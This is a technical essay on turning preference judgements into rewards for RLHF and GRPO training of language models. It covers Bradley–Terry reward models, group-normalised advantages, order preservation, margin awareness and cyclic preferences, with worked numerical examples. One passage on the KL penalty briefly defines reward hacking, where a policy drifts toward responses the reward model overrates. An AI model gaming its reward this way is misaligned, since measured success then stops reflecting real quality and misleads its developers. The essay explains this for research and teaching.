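# Reward design criteria for preference-based reinforcement learning of language models

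## From preference judgements to policy updates

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training that usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from curated answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge decides which are better, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the judge is often a second model trained on human choices. Developers use the method for qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or whether medical advice includes the important caveats.

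A preference judgement has the form "this response is better than that one", but the algorithm needs a number for every response, called the reward, so the judgements must be converted into rewards. Many sets of rewards fit the same judgements, and they train the model differently. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building rewards from rankings, sets out two properties that rewards should have. Order preservation means that a better response gets a higher reward, and margin awareness means that the gap between two rewards matches the gap in quality between the two responses. Order preservation is hard to dispute, but margin awareness is more contentious because some methods deliberately discard the size of the gaps.

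### One training step, in order

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. For example, sampling from it four times with the prompt "Why does the sky appear blue?" might yield four different answers. A reward model, which is trained on preference data, then scores or compares the answers, and some rule converts its output into one reward per answer. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the policy's average reward for this prompt, from each reward to get that answer's advantage. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. The slightly changed policy is then used on the next batch of prompts. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, training usually takes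 thousands or millions of batches.

People cannot judge that many responses live, so they do their judging before training and alongside it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a large open-weight model, describes a typical arrangement. Every two weeks, the company collected new human labels on 200 to 300 prompts, with responses from its latest checkpoints and comparable outside models. Five annotators labelled each pair of responses, and the final label was the mean of the three labels that agreed most. The company used these labels to calibrate the reward model that judged responses during training.

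Preference-based methods ask people for comparisons rather than scores because comparisons are easier to give. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better.

All of this assumes that a response has a true quality, usually called its oracle quality and written *q*, which training never observes directly. Reflection AI's data give some support to collapsing clarity, tone, coverage and safety into one number. In a factor analysis of annotators' ratings on separate attributes, a single dominant factor emerged and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. However, the makeup of that factor changed during training. Coverage mattered most to annotators while the checkpoints were weak, and focus gained weight as they improved. A single quality number therefore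 seems a fair approximation for one batch of responses, but a less reliable one across a whole training run.

### Discriminative and generative reward models

A discriminative reward model outputs one number per response. Its builders usually take a pretrained language model and add a small linear layer that maps the model's internal state at the last token to a single score. Nobody has supplied target scores, so training must infer them from comparisons. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item *i* a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

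$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. To train the reward model, one maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices, which means minimising, for each prompt *x* with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

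If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, and Zhao both point out, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt therefore changes no predicted preference. Because the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, a score of 3.2 on one prompt and 1.5 on another does not show that the first response was better, and a high score is not evidence that a response is good in absolute terms.

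A generative reward model receives a prompt, two responses and an instruction on how to judge them, and generates a label, A or B, as text. Its training loss is the usual one for text prediction, the negative log-probability of the label that matches the human choice. Recent versions write an analysis of both responses before the label. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt of this kind, with instructions to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, and not to let the length or order of the responses influence the verdict. The instruction about order is there because such models favour one position over the other, and Wang and colleagues assign responses to the two positions at random to cancel this effect.

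A discriminative model outputs the reward directly, but a generative model's output has to be converted into one. One common method compares each sampled response with a reference response, which the policy produces by always picking the most likely next token. The reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the sampled response's label. Another method compares the sampled responses with each other. As a baseline, *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on long-form writing, compares every pair of responses to a query and uses each response's win rate as its reward. Four responses need six comparisons, but sixteen need 120, and *IRPM* (2026) identifies this quadratic growth as the main obstacle to using pairwise judges in training. Comparing each response with a few fixed ones, known as anchor responses, takes less computation.

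There is evidence that the choice among these constructions matters, because not all of them preserve good judgement. Wang and colleagues trained a discriminative and a generative reward model on the same preference labels, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter language model. The generative model was clearly better on benchmarks for picking the better of two responses. They then trained a policy with each reward model, using label probabilities as the generative model's reward. On AlpacaEval2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed competitor, the generative model's policy scored 31.4% and the discriminative model's scored 30.5%. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the gap on AlpacaEval2 was wider, at 35.8% against 33.2%, but the generative model's policy scored lower on WildBench, another chat benchmark, at 48.3 against 49.8.

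Wang and colleagues blame the conversion. A label probability expresses how confident the judge is, which need not track how much better the response is, and when the judge reasons first, the probabilities often collapse and lose useful gradations. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison was unequal because the generative model also trained on human-written rationales that the discriminative model never saw. If anything, this makes the result more puzzling, since the extra information improved the rankings but did little for the policy. Generative models also don't always rank better, as Lambert reports that they tend to trail conventional ones on reward-model evaluations.

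### From rewards to an update

Whatever the source of the rewards, they act on the policy through one formula. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to response *y* on prompt *x*, and *J* for the expected reward. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself samples. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes *y* more likely. The advantage *A* multiplies it. An advantage of 2 pushes twice as hard as an advantage of 1, and a negative one pushes the other way. One could put the raw reward in place of *A* and the average would come out the same, because subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected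 gradient unchanged. The baseline earns its keep by cutting noise: with few samples per prompt, raw rewards make the estimate swing widely from batch to batch.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm on which much early RLHF relied, obtains its baseline from a critic. This is an additional model, typically a copy of the language model, that learns to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO also takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and it needs a brake to stop those steps from going too far. It computes the ratio $\rho$ between the probability of a token under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and then maximises

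$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the gradient from a token with a positive advantage once the token has become 1.2 times as likely as it was before the update. This limits how far one batch can move the policy. Clipping does not change the advantages, so within the permitted range a response with a larger advantage still has a larger effect on the update.

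The critic is expensive to hold in memory and awkward to train. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of *m* responses, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_m$, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_m)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_m)}.$$

This is group normalisation. Every token of response *i* gets the same advantage $A_i$, and the PPO-style clipping stays in place. Subtracting the group mean also cancels the arbitrary per-prompt constant in Bradley–Terry scores. Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects on how reward gaps influence the policy. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator because the standard deviation is zero when all rewards in a group are equal. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-optimisation losses, includes this constant in its definition. Such a group provides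 no learning signal anyway, since every numerator is also zero. When Reflection AI selected questions for training its model to admit ignorance, it scored sixteen responses to each candidate question and discarded those where all sixteen earned the same reward.

The objective often includes a penalty to keep the policy from drifting into strange responses that the reward model overrates. Such drift is one form of reward hacking, a rise in measured reward without a rise in real quality. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the policy and a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A coefficient $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The standard RLHF recipe with PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each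 token, whereas GRPO normally adds it to the loss as a separate term, so that it does not pass through the normalisation. Lambert notes that many recent training runs for reasoning omit the penalty.

For the case where the penalty applies to the reward, Zhao derives the policy that would strike the ideal balance:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Under this formula, a reward gap of $\Delta$ between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, relative to the reference policy. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a gap of 3 by about 20. The policy that training would reach if it ran to completion therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as their signs.

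### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose three of the four answers to the question about the sky are good, with oracle qualities of 9, 8 and 7, and the fourth is bad, with a quality of 1. Suppose also that the reward model is perfect, so each reward equals the quality. The mean reward is 6.25. The squared deviations from it add up to 38.75, so the standard deviation is √(38.75/4), or about 3.11.

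| Response | Oracle quality | Deviation from the mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| B | 8 | 1.75 | 0.56 |
| C | 7 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| D | 1 | −5.25 | −1.69 |

The strongest push is away from D, and it is nearly twice the size of the push towards A. Response C has a small positive advantage even though two of its three rivals are better, because D pulls the mean below it. Dividing by four follows the definition in Wang and colleagues' appendix. Some software divides by three instead, the usual correction for small samples. In a group of four, this shrinks every advantage by 13%, to 0.77, 0.49, 0.21 and −1.46, but does not alter their proportions. *OR Else* lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

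A real training run has only the rewards, not the column of qualities, and each of the two criteria describes a way those rewards can go wrong. Swapping the rewards of B and C breaks the order, so the update favours the worse of the two. This is a small error because B and C are close in quality. Swapping the rewards of A and D is more serious because it makes training push hardest towards the one bad answer in the group.

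The other kind of failure keeps the responses in the right order but distorts the gaps between them. If a flawless judge compares all six pairs and each response's reward is its number of wins, A gets 3, B gets 2, C gets 1 and D gets 0. The reward then falls by the same amount from C to D as from A to B, even though quality falls by six points from C to D and only one from A to B.

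## Keeping responses in the right order

The win counts 3, 2, 1 and 0 misstate the quality gaps between the four answers about the sky, but they put the answers in the right order, which is all that order preservation requires. A reward *r* preserves order on a prompt *x* if, for every two responses,

$$q(x,y_i) > q(x,y_j) \;\Rightarrow\; r(x,y_i) > r(x,y_j).$$

This is Wang and colleagues' definition, with oracle quality in place of their preference symbol. Like group normalisation, it compares only responses to the same prompt.

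The definition allows equally good responses to receive different rewards, which can harm training. If a group consists of two equally good answers with rewards of 7.0 and 7.1, group normalisation turns the difference into advantages of −1 and +1, and training pushes the policy towards one answer and away from the other although neither is better. A stricter definition would also require equal rewards for equally good responses. The current definition already rules out equal rewards for unequal responses. For example, a pass/fail reward that gives 1 to A, B and C and 0 to D never ranks a worse response above a better one, but it violates the definition because it does not separate A from C.

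Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward puts in the right order, so a reward that preserves order has an accuracy of 100%. Accuracy doesn't reflect how much each mistake changes the advantages. Four responses make six pairs. If the reward model swaps the rewards of B and C, it gets five pairs right, or 83%, and swapping C and D gives the same accuracy. But the first mistake only exchanges two small positive advantages, 0.56 and 0.24, while the second gives the good answer C an advantage of −1.69 and the bad answer D an advantage of +0.24.

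Any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards, such as doubling, cubing or exponentiating them, also preserves the order of the responses. By this criterion, the rewards 9, 8, 7, 1 are as good as 3, 2, 1, 0 or 100, 8, 7, 1. Whether they work equally well in practice depends on how the developer uses them.

### Where order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right. They call the property order consistency and require, for any two distinct prompt–response pairs with true rewards $r_1, r_2$ and learned rewards $\hat r_1, \hat r_2$, that

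$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0.$$

The ordering requirement also applies to responses to different prompts, and it cannot hold for ties, because the product is then zero. The reasoning is that a reward model is meant to identify good responses. An increasing transformation of the true reward changes the predicted preference probabilities but not which response is best. The probabilities therefore need not be right, and an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley–Terry model.

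Nobody observes the true order, so Sun and colleagues work with annotators' labels. They assume that an annotator orders a pair correctly with a probability $\xi(\Delta r)$ that rises with the true gap $\Delta r$ and never falls below one half. If $\hat H$ is the model's prediction of which response wins and *h* is the annotator's label, they define order consistency as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}[h = \hat H],$$

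the probability that prediction and label agree. (They call this quantity a loss, but higher is better.) They then prove a bound. Suppose the agreement is at least $1-\delta\epsilon$, with $0<\delta<1$ and $\epsilon<3/20$, and suppose that on all but a fraction $\kappa$ of pairs the annotators' accuracy is at least $\sqrt{\epsilon^2+1-3\epsilon}+\epsilon$. The model's order then matches the true order with probability at least

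$$1-4\epsilon-\kappa-\delta.$$

The bound is weak at realistic levels of label noise. With $\delta=\epsilon=0.05$, it guarantees 75% minus $\kappa$, but only if the model matches 99.75% of the labels and the annotators are right about 97% of the time on nearly every pair. If 5% of the labels are wrong, which is the low end of the range that Sun and colleagues consider realistic, even a perfect model agrees with only 95% of them. The best choice of $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ then guarantees about 11%, while random guessing would get 50%. The proposition therefore supports the idea that matching clean labels leads to the true order, but it gives no useful estimate for an actual reward model.

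Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers that learn to label each response separately as chosen or rejected. They did more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets, using an existing reward model in place of annotators. They tested both kinds of model with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes many responses to a prompt (500 in the main comparison) and the reward model being tested picks the one with the highest score. The classifiers generally did better, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues did not train policies with PPO because each of the 12,000 set-ups would have needed its own fine-tuning run.

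The argument is sound for best-of-N selection. Best-of-N selects A whether the rewards are 9, 8, 7, 1 or 3, 2, 1, 0, and the order of the other three responses makes no difference. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward. Sun and colleagues extend the claim to these problems because the best action is again the one with the highest reward. A later survey by Sun and van der Schaar (2025), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, also connects the idea to tasks such as best-of-N.

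This argument is harder to apply to training a policy, because a policy is a distribution over responses and the algorithm maximises its average reward. Suppose one policy always writes C, while another writes A half the time and D the other half. Their average qualities are 7 and 5. With win counts as rewards, their averages are 1 and 1.5, so the worse policy gets the higher average reward even though the rewards order all four responses correctly. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, a policy that could represent any distribution would learn to always write A, whether the reward was quality or win counts. Actual runs stop well before that point and often include the penalty, so they produce mixtures of responses, and the ranking of mixtures depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

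### Order and the direction of an update

Wang and colleagues claim that order preservation makes policy updates "directionally consistent" with preferences, so that training consistently reinforces the better responses. This is partly true under GRPO. Group normalisation shifts and rescales all rewards in a group in the same way, so a better response always gets a larger advantage than a worse one. However, the advantage is positive only if the response's reward is above the group mean. The table shows the four answers under three sets of order-preserving rewards.

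| Response | Advantage, rewards 9, 8, 7, 1 | Advantage, rewards 3, 2, 1, 0 | Advantage, rewards 100, 8, 7, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.45 | −0.51 |
| C | 0.24 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| D | −1.69 | −1.34 | −0.68 |

Spacing the rewards evenly changes C's advantage from +0.24 to −0.45, so training discourages a good answer that it would otherwise have reinforced. If the top reward is stretched, B's advantage also becomes negative. As long as the rewards are not all equal, the top response has a positive advantage and the bottom one a negative advantage, but the order does not determine the signs for the responses in between.

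The flip is a mistake only if the aim is high average quality and the gaps in quality are real. C wins one comparison out of three, which is below average, so a developer who wants to maximise the win rate should want C to become less likely. Objecting to the flip therefore means accepting that these gaps matter, which is the argument for margin awareness.

Signs can also flip when the rewards are perfect. If the policy had not sampled D, the mean of the other three would have been 8 and C would have fallen below it. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) measured how often this happens on maths problems by comparing the sign of each response's advantage in a small group with its sign in a group of 128. Disagreements were most common in groups of two and four. Kim then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and reversed a random fraction of the advantages. Reversing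 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%. This probably overstates the harm from flips like C's, because random reversals also affect the best and worst responses, whereas a distortion that preserves order can only flip the ones in the middle.

Kim's remedy is to subtract the group's median instead of its mean. With two responses per prompt contributing to the update, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 78.90% to 83.54%, close to the 84.53% that ordinary GRPO reached with eight. The change also bears on Wang and colleagues' claim, because with a median baseline the sign of an advantage depends only on the response's rank, so all order-preserving rewards produce the same signs. However, about half of every group gets a negative advantage, even when only one response is bad. In the running example, C's advantage would be negative under all three sets of rewards.

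### Preserving only the sign

Reinforcement learning tends to make answers longer, and developers often counter this by adjusting the reward to favour brevity. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) require any such adjustment to leave every advantage with the sign that quality alone would give it. This is looser than order preservation in one respect, since a concise good answer may rank above a slightly better one as long as both keep positive advantages. But a reward can preserve order and still violate this requirement, as the example of C shows.

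Adjusting some rewards can move another response from above the group mean to below it, or the reverse, even if that response's own reward doesn't change. If response *i* receives a bonus $\delta_i$ and the average bonus in the group is $\bar\delta$, the response's reward relative to the mean changes by $\delta_i-\bar\delta$. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 1, and A and B each get 2 extra points for brevity. The rewards become 11, 10, 7 and 1, and the mean rises from 6.25 to 7.25. C is now below average, although its own reward and the order of the four responses are unchanged.

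Weng and colleagues measured how common this is by applying an existing length-control method to stored groups of responses. With graded rewards, the method reversed 11.73% of the signs on average across three reward sources. When they first converted the same rewards to zeros and ones, it reversed 0.30%. Graded rewards often leave responses just above or below the mean, where a small shift is enough to reverse the sign.

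They also corrected the reversals during training and measured how much of the quality gain from reinforcement learning remained when responses were about a third shorter. Without correction, 75.5% of the gain remained. Setting the reversed advantages to zero raised this to 86.8%, flipping them back while keeping their adjusted size gave 83.6%, and restoring the original advantages gave 80.0%. All three corrections helped, so the reversals do harm training. Oddly, removing these advantages worked better than correcting their sign. Perhaps responses so close to the mean carry little useful signal in either direction.

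Correct signs were not sufficient either. Weng and colleagues' method adds bonuses only to shorter responses that already have positive advantages, and shrinks the bonuses when those responses differ clearly in quality. It kept 102.0% of the gain. A version with fixed-strength bonuses also preserved every sign but kept only 82.0%.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A reward can match all of a judge's preferences only if those preferences put the responses in a consistent order. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward that matched all three preferences would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible.

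Such a cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward agreeing with the majority on every pair exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, provided no pair is exactly tied. For three responses, they find by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings are cyclic. They also prove, for two standard models of randomly drawn annotators, that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This last result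 concerns whether at least one cycle exists among many responses, and it assumes that no response is overwhelmingly more popular than the rest. A reward can still put three nearly equal answers above a bad one when the majority preferences among those three form a cycle.

AI judges produce cycles too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had several models compare every pair among four candidate responses. Cycles appeared in 5.0% of GPT-5.2's evaluations and 8.2% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, and a judge's accuracy did not reliably predict its cycle rate. The paper attributes the cycles mainly to random error. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion because it found that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. This evidence is limited, because a consistent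 ranking may be easier to learn from even if the cycles reflected real preferences. Repeating the comparisons would be a better test, since cycles caused by random error should usually disappear as votes accumulate, while those caused by a divided population should persist.

Whatever its cause, a cycle has to become a set of rewards. If each response's reward is its number of wins, A, B and C get one each, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The Kemeny rule avoids this by choosing the ranking that the fewest votes contradict. Suppose a judge compares each pair eight times. A beats B by 6 votes to 2, B beats C by 7 to 1, and C beats A by 5 to 3. There are six possible rankings:

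| Ranking, best first | Votes in agreement | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 + 7 + 3 = 16 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 7 + 5 + 2 = 14 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 2 + 3 + 7 = 12 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 | 14 |
| C, B, A | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 | 16 |

The rule ranks the responses A, B, C, which overrides the narrowest of the three majorities, the 5 to 3 preference for C over A. Each response's reward is the number of responses ranked below it, so A gets 2, B gets 1 and C gets 0.

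Checking every ranking soon becomes impractical, since eight responses can be ranked in 40,320 ways and sixteen in about 21 trillion. As a shortcut, Wang and colleagues accept pairwise results in order of their difference in votes, in this example B over C and then A over B. Those two results imply A over C, so they discard the majority for C over A. Liu and colleagues in *Voting with the Graph* use a different shortcut within GRPO. They find an approximate ranking, drop the comparisons that contradict it, and set each response's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, their method came first or second on all seven measures, but the margins were often small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it scored 52.9 and the next-best method 52.0, each with a reported spread of 1.1.

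The Kemeny rule finds the ranking that best fits the votes, which may not be the true one. A judge that always favours longer answers produces no cycles, so the rule changes nothing and the bias remains in the rewards. The rule can also create distinctions that the evidence does not support. With a single vote per pair, three responses in a cycle have three equally good rankings, each contradicting one vote. The choice among them is arbitrary, but the resulting reward gaps affect training like any others.

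### Keeping several dimensions

Another response to cycles is to stop forcing preferences into a single score. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, build on a preference model that represents each response as a point in several separate planes. Each plane can capture a different aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy against fluency. Within one plane, where response *i* has coordinates $(a_i, b_i)$, its score against response *j* is

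$$s(i,j) = b_i a_j - a_i b_j.$$

If the two points lie at distance 1 from the origin, this score is the sine of the angle between them. Three such points spaced 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each beats the next by 0.87. The logistic function converts that score to a preference probability of about 70%. The model's overall score for a pair is a weighted sum of the scores from all the planes.

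During training, Umer and colleagues average each response's scores against the rest of its group separately for each plane, normalise the averages within that plane, and sum the results with weights that depend on the prompt. This again gives each response a single advantage, so the update does not preserve the cycles. In the example with three points, each response wins once and loses once by the same amount, so its average is zero and the policy learns nothing, just as with win counts. The update does, however, reflect a balance among several aspects of quality.

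That balance seems to help. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval2, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size. With only one plane it reached 44.21%, so most of the improvement came from going from one plane to three. A single plane can already represent a cycle, so that ability probably explains little of the improvement. When Umer and colleagues normalised all the planes together instead of separately, the win rate fell by roughly 4 points and the average response grew from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens. This fits their explanation that separate normalisation stops any one trait, such as length, from dominating the reward. The main comparison used only one starting model and one preference dataset, so the best number of planes may well differ for other models or datasets.

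### Benchmark pairs and the policy's own responses

Developers usually measure a reward model's pairwise accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of response pairs with known labels. But training depends on how well the model orders the responses that the current policy writes.

Those responses are often harder to tell apart. Suppose a judge orders a pair correctly with probability $\sigma(\Delta r)$, one of the error patterns that Sun and colleagues use for annotators. The judge is right 95% of the time when the reward gap $\Delta r$ is 3, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.5. It would do very well on a benchmark that pairs good answers with poor ones, but only moderately well at ordering several similar answers from one policy. Sun and colleagues found that such similarity is normal. The average gap between two responses drawn at random from the same model was about as small as the gap between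 the two middle-ranked responses out of ten.

The policy also changes during training, but the benchmark does not. Sun and van der Schaar describe a related problem in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's recorded decisions. One mistake takes the learner into a situation that the recordings do not cover, where it makes more mistakes. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's data, the bound on total errors over *T* steps grows as $T^2\epsilon$. If the training data instead come from situations that the learner itself reaches, the bound grows only as $T\epsilon$. A reward model does not compound its own errors step by step, so these bounds do not apply to it, but it still helps to train it on responses from the current policy. For example, Reflection AI labels responses from its latest checkpoints every two weeks.

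Training makes the policy more likely to produce highly rewarded responses, including those that the reward model overrates. A flaw that affects 1% of benchmark pairs can therefore affect a large share of the policy's responses by the end of training.

These differences may also explain why the generative reward models of Wang and colleagues did so well on ranking benchmarks but improved the policy so little. They cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues later trained better policies with the same kind of judge by building the rewards from rankings instead of label probabilities. Even if a reward model orders all of the policy's own responses correctly, the policy can still learn slowly if their rewards barely differ.

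## Making reward gaps proportional to quality gaps

Margin awareness is a stricter criterion than order preservation. A reward is margin-aware on a prompt *x* if there is a positive number *b* such that, for every two responses,

$$r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)=b\,\big[q(x,y_i)-q(x,y_j)\big].$$

If *b* is 2, a response that is 3 quality points better than another gets 6 more points of reward. Holding one response $y_0$ fixed in place of $y_j$ and rearranging gives

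$$r(x,y)=b\,q(x,y)+d,\qquad d=r(x,y_0)-b\,q(x,y_0).$$

Within a prompt, then, the reward must be a positive affine transformation of quality, meaning a straight-line function with a positive slope. Fahrenheit and Celsius are related in this way. They have different zeros and units, but if one temperature difference is six times another in Celsius, it is also six times the other in Fahrenheit.

For the four answers about the sky, with qualities of 9, 8, 7 and 1, the rewards 19, 17, 15 and 3 are margin-aware, with *b* = 2 and *d* = 1. The win counts 3, 2, 1 and 0 are not, because the gap between C and D equals the gap between A and B when it should be six times as large. Every margin-aware reward preserves order, since *b* is positive. It also gives equally good responses equal rewards, which order preservation doesn't require.

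### Why such rewards give the right advantages

Wang and colleagues justify the criterion by comparing training on the reward with training on oracle quality itself. Suppose a group of *m* responses has qualities $q_1,\dots,q_m$, with mean $\mu_q$ and standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and each reward is $r_i=bq_i+d$. The mean reward is

$$\mu_r=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(bq_i+d)=b\mu_q+d.$$

Subtracting it from each reward removes *d* and leaves $r_i-\mu_r=b(q_i-\mu_q)$. Every deviation is *b* times as large as before, so the standard deviation is too:

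$$\sigma_r=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m b^2(q_i-\mu_q)^2}=b\,\sigma_q.$$

Dividing one by the other cancels *b*:

$$A_i^{(r)}=\frac{b(q_i-\mu_q)}{b\,\sigma_q}=\frac{q_i-\mu_q}{\sigma_q}=A_i^{(q)}.$$

The advantages are exactly those that GRPO would compute from the true qualities. For example, the rewards 19, 17, 15 and 3 have a mean of 13.5 and a standard deviation of 6.22, so A's advantage is 5.5/6.22, or 0.88, the same as with the qualities themselves. (The printed proof has *b* where it needs *d* in two lines, but the result stands.)

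Wang and colleagues leave out clipping to keep the proof simple. This doesn't change the result, because the two sets of advantages are equal and clipping treats them identically. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator makes the advantages slightly unequal, but the difference is noticeable only when the rewards are so compressed that their standard deviation is close to that constant.

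The paper also concludes that reward gaps must be proportional to quality gaps, but its derivation shows only that proportional gaps are sufficient. They are also necessary for groups of three or more. If the two sets of advantages agree in a group, then $r_i=(\sigma_r/\sigma_q)(q_i-\mu_q)+\mu_r$, which is a straight line in $q_i$. Any two responses of different quality determine that line, and every group containing both must share it, so all responses lie on it. Proportional gaps are not necessary for groups of two. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the advantages in such a group are always +1 and −1, so only the sign of the gap matters.

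A simple case gives some idea of how much harm a given distortion does, which the proof does not measure. Suppose the policy chooses among only the four answers, with equal probability, and training can adjust a separate score for each one. A small GRPO update then raises average quality at a rate proportional to the correlation between the rewards and the qualities. That correlation is 1 for a margin-aware reward, 0.90 for the win counts, and 0.57 for the rewards 100, 8, 7 and 1. Any order-preserving reward improves average quality in this setting, so the gaps affect only how fast it improves. Improvement is not guaranteed in a real language model, because its responses share parameters and an update that makes one answer more likely changes the probabilities of many others.

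### What a quality gap means

Wang and colleagues assume that an oracle quality exists and that its gaps are meaningful. But it is not obvious what it means for answer C to be six times as far below answer A as answer B is. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, defines such ratios through choices between lotteries. A policy is a lottery in this sense because it produces each possible response to a prompt with some probability.

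The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to measure quality gaps, using a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. To place answer C on a scale from D to A, one asks which lottery between A and D is exactly as good as getting C for certain. If that lottery gives a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of D, then C lies three quarters of the way from D to A. Quality scores of 9 for A, 7 for C and 1 for D match this judgement, because 7 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 9.

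Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a scale of this kind exists if preferences between lotteries satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: any two lotteries can be compared.
- Transitivity: if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and D, some lottery between A and D is exactly as good as B.
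- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then mixing each of them with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference.

Under these conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that a better lottery always has a higher average utility. These utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. We can choose the zero and the unit freely, but the utilities of A and D then determine the utility of everything between them. Margin awareness allows the same freedom within a prompt.

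This explains why win counts gave an even mixture of A and D a higher average reward than a policy that always writes C. Let $p$ be the probability that the mixed policy writes A. Its average quality is $9p+1(1-p)=1+8p$, which exceeds C's quality of 7 only when $p$ is above 75%. With win counts, its average reward is $3p$, which exceeds C's reward of 1 when $p$ is above 33%. Between those two thresholds, the mixed policy gets a higher average reward than C despite its lower average quality. The even mixture, with $p$ at 50%, falls in that range.

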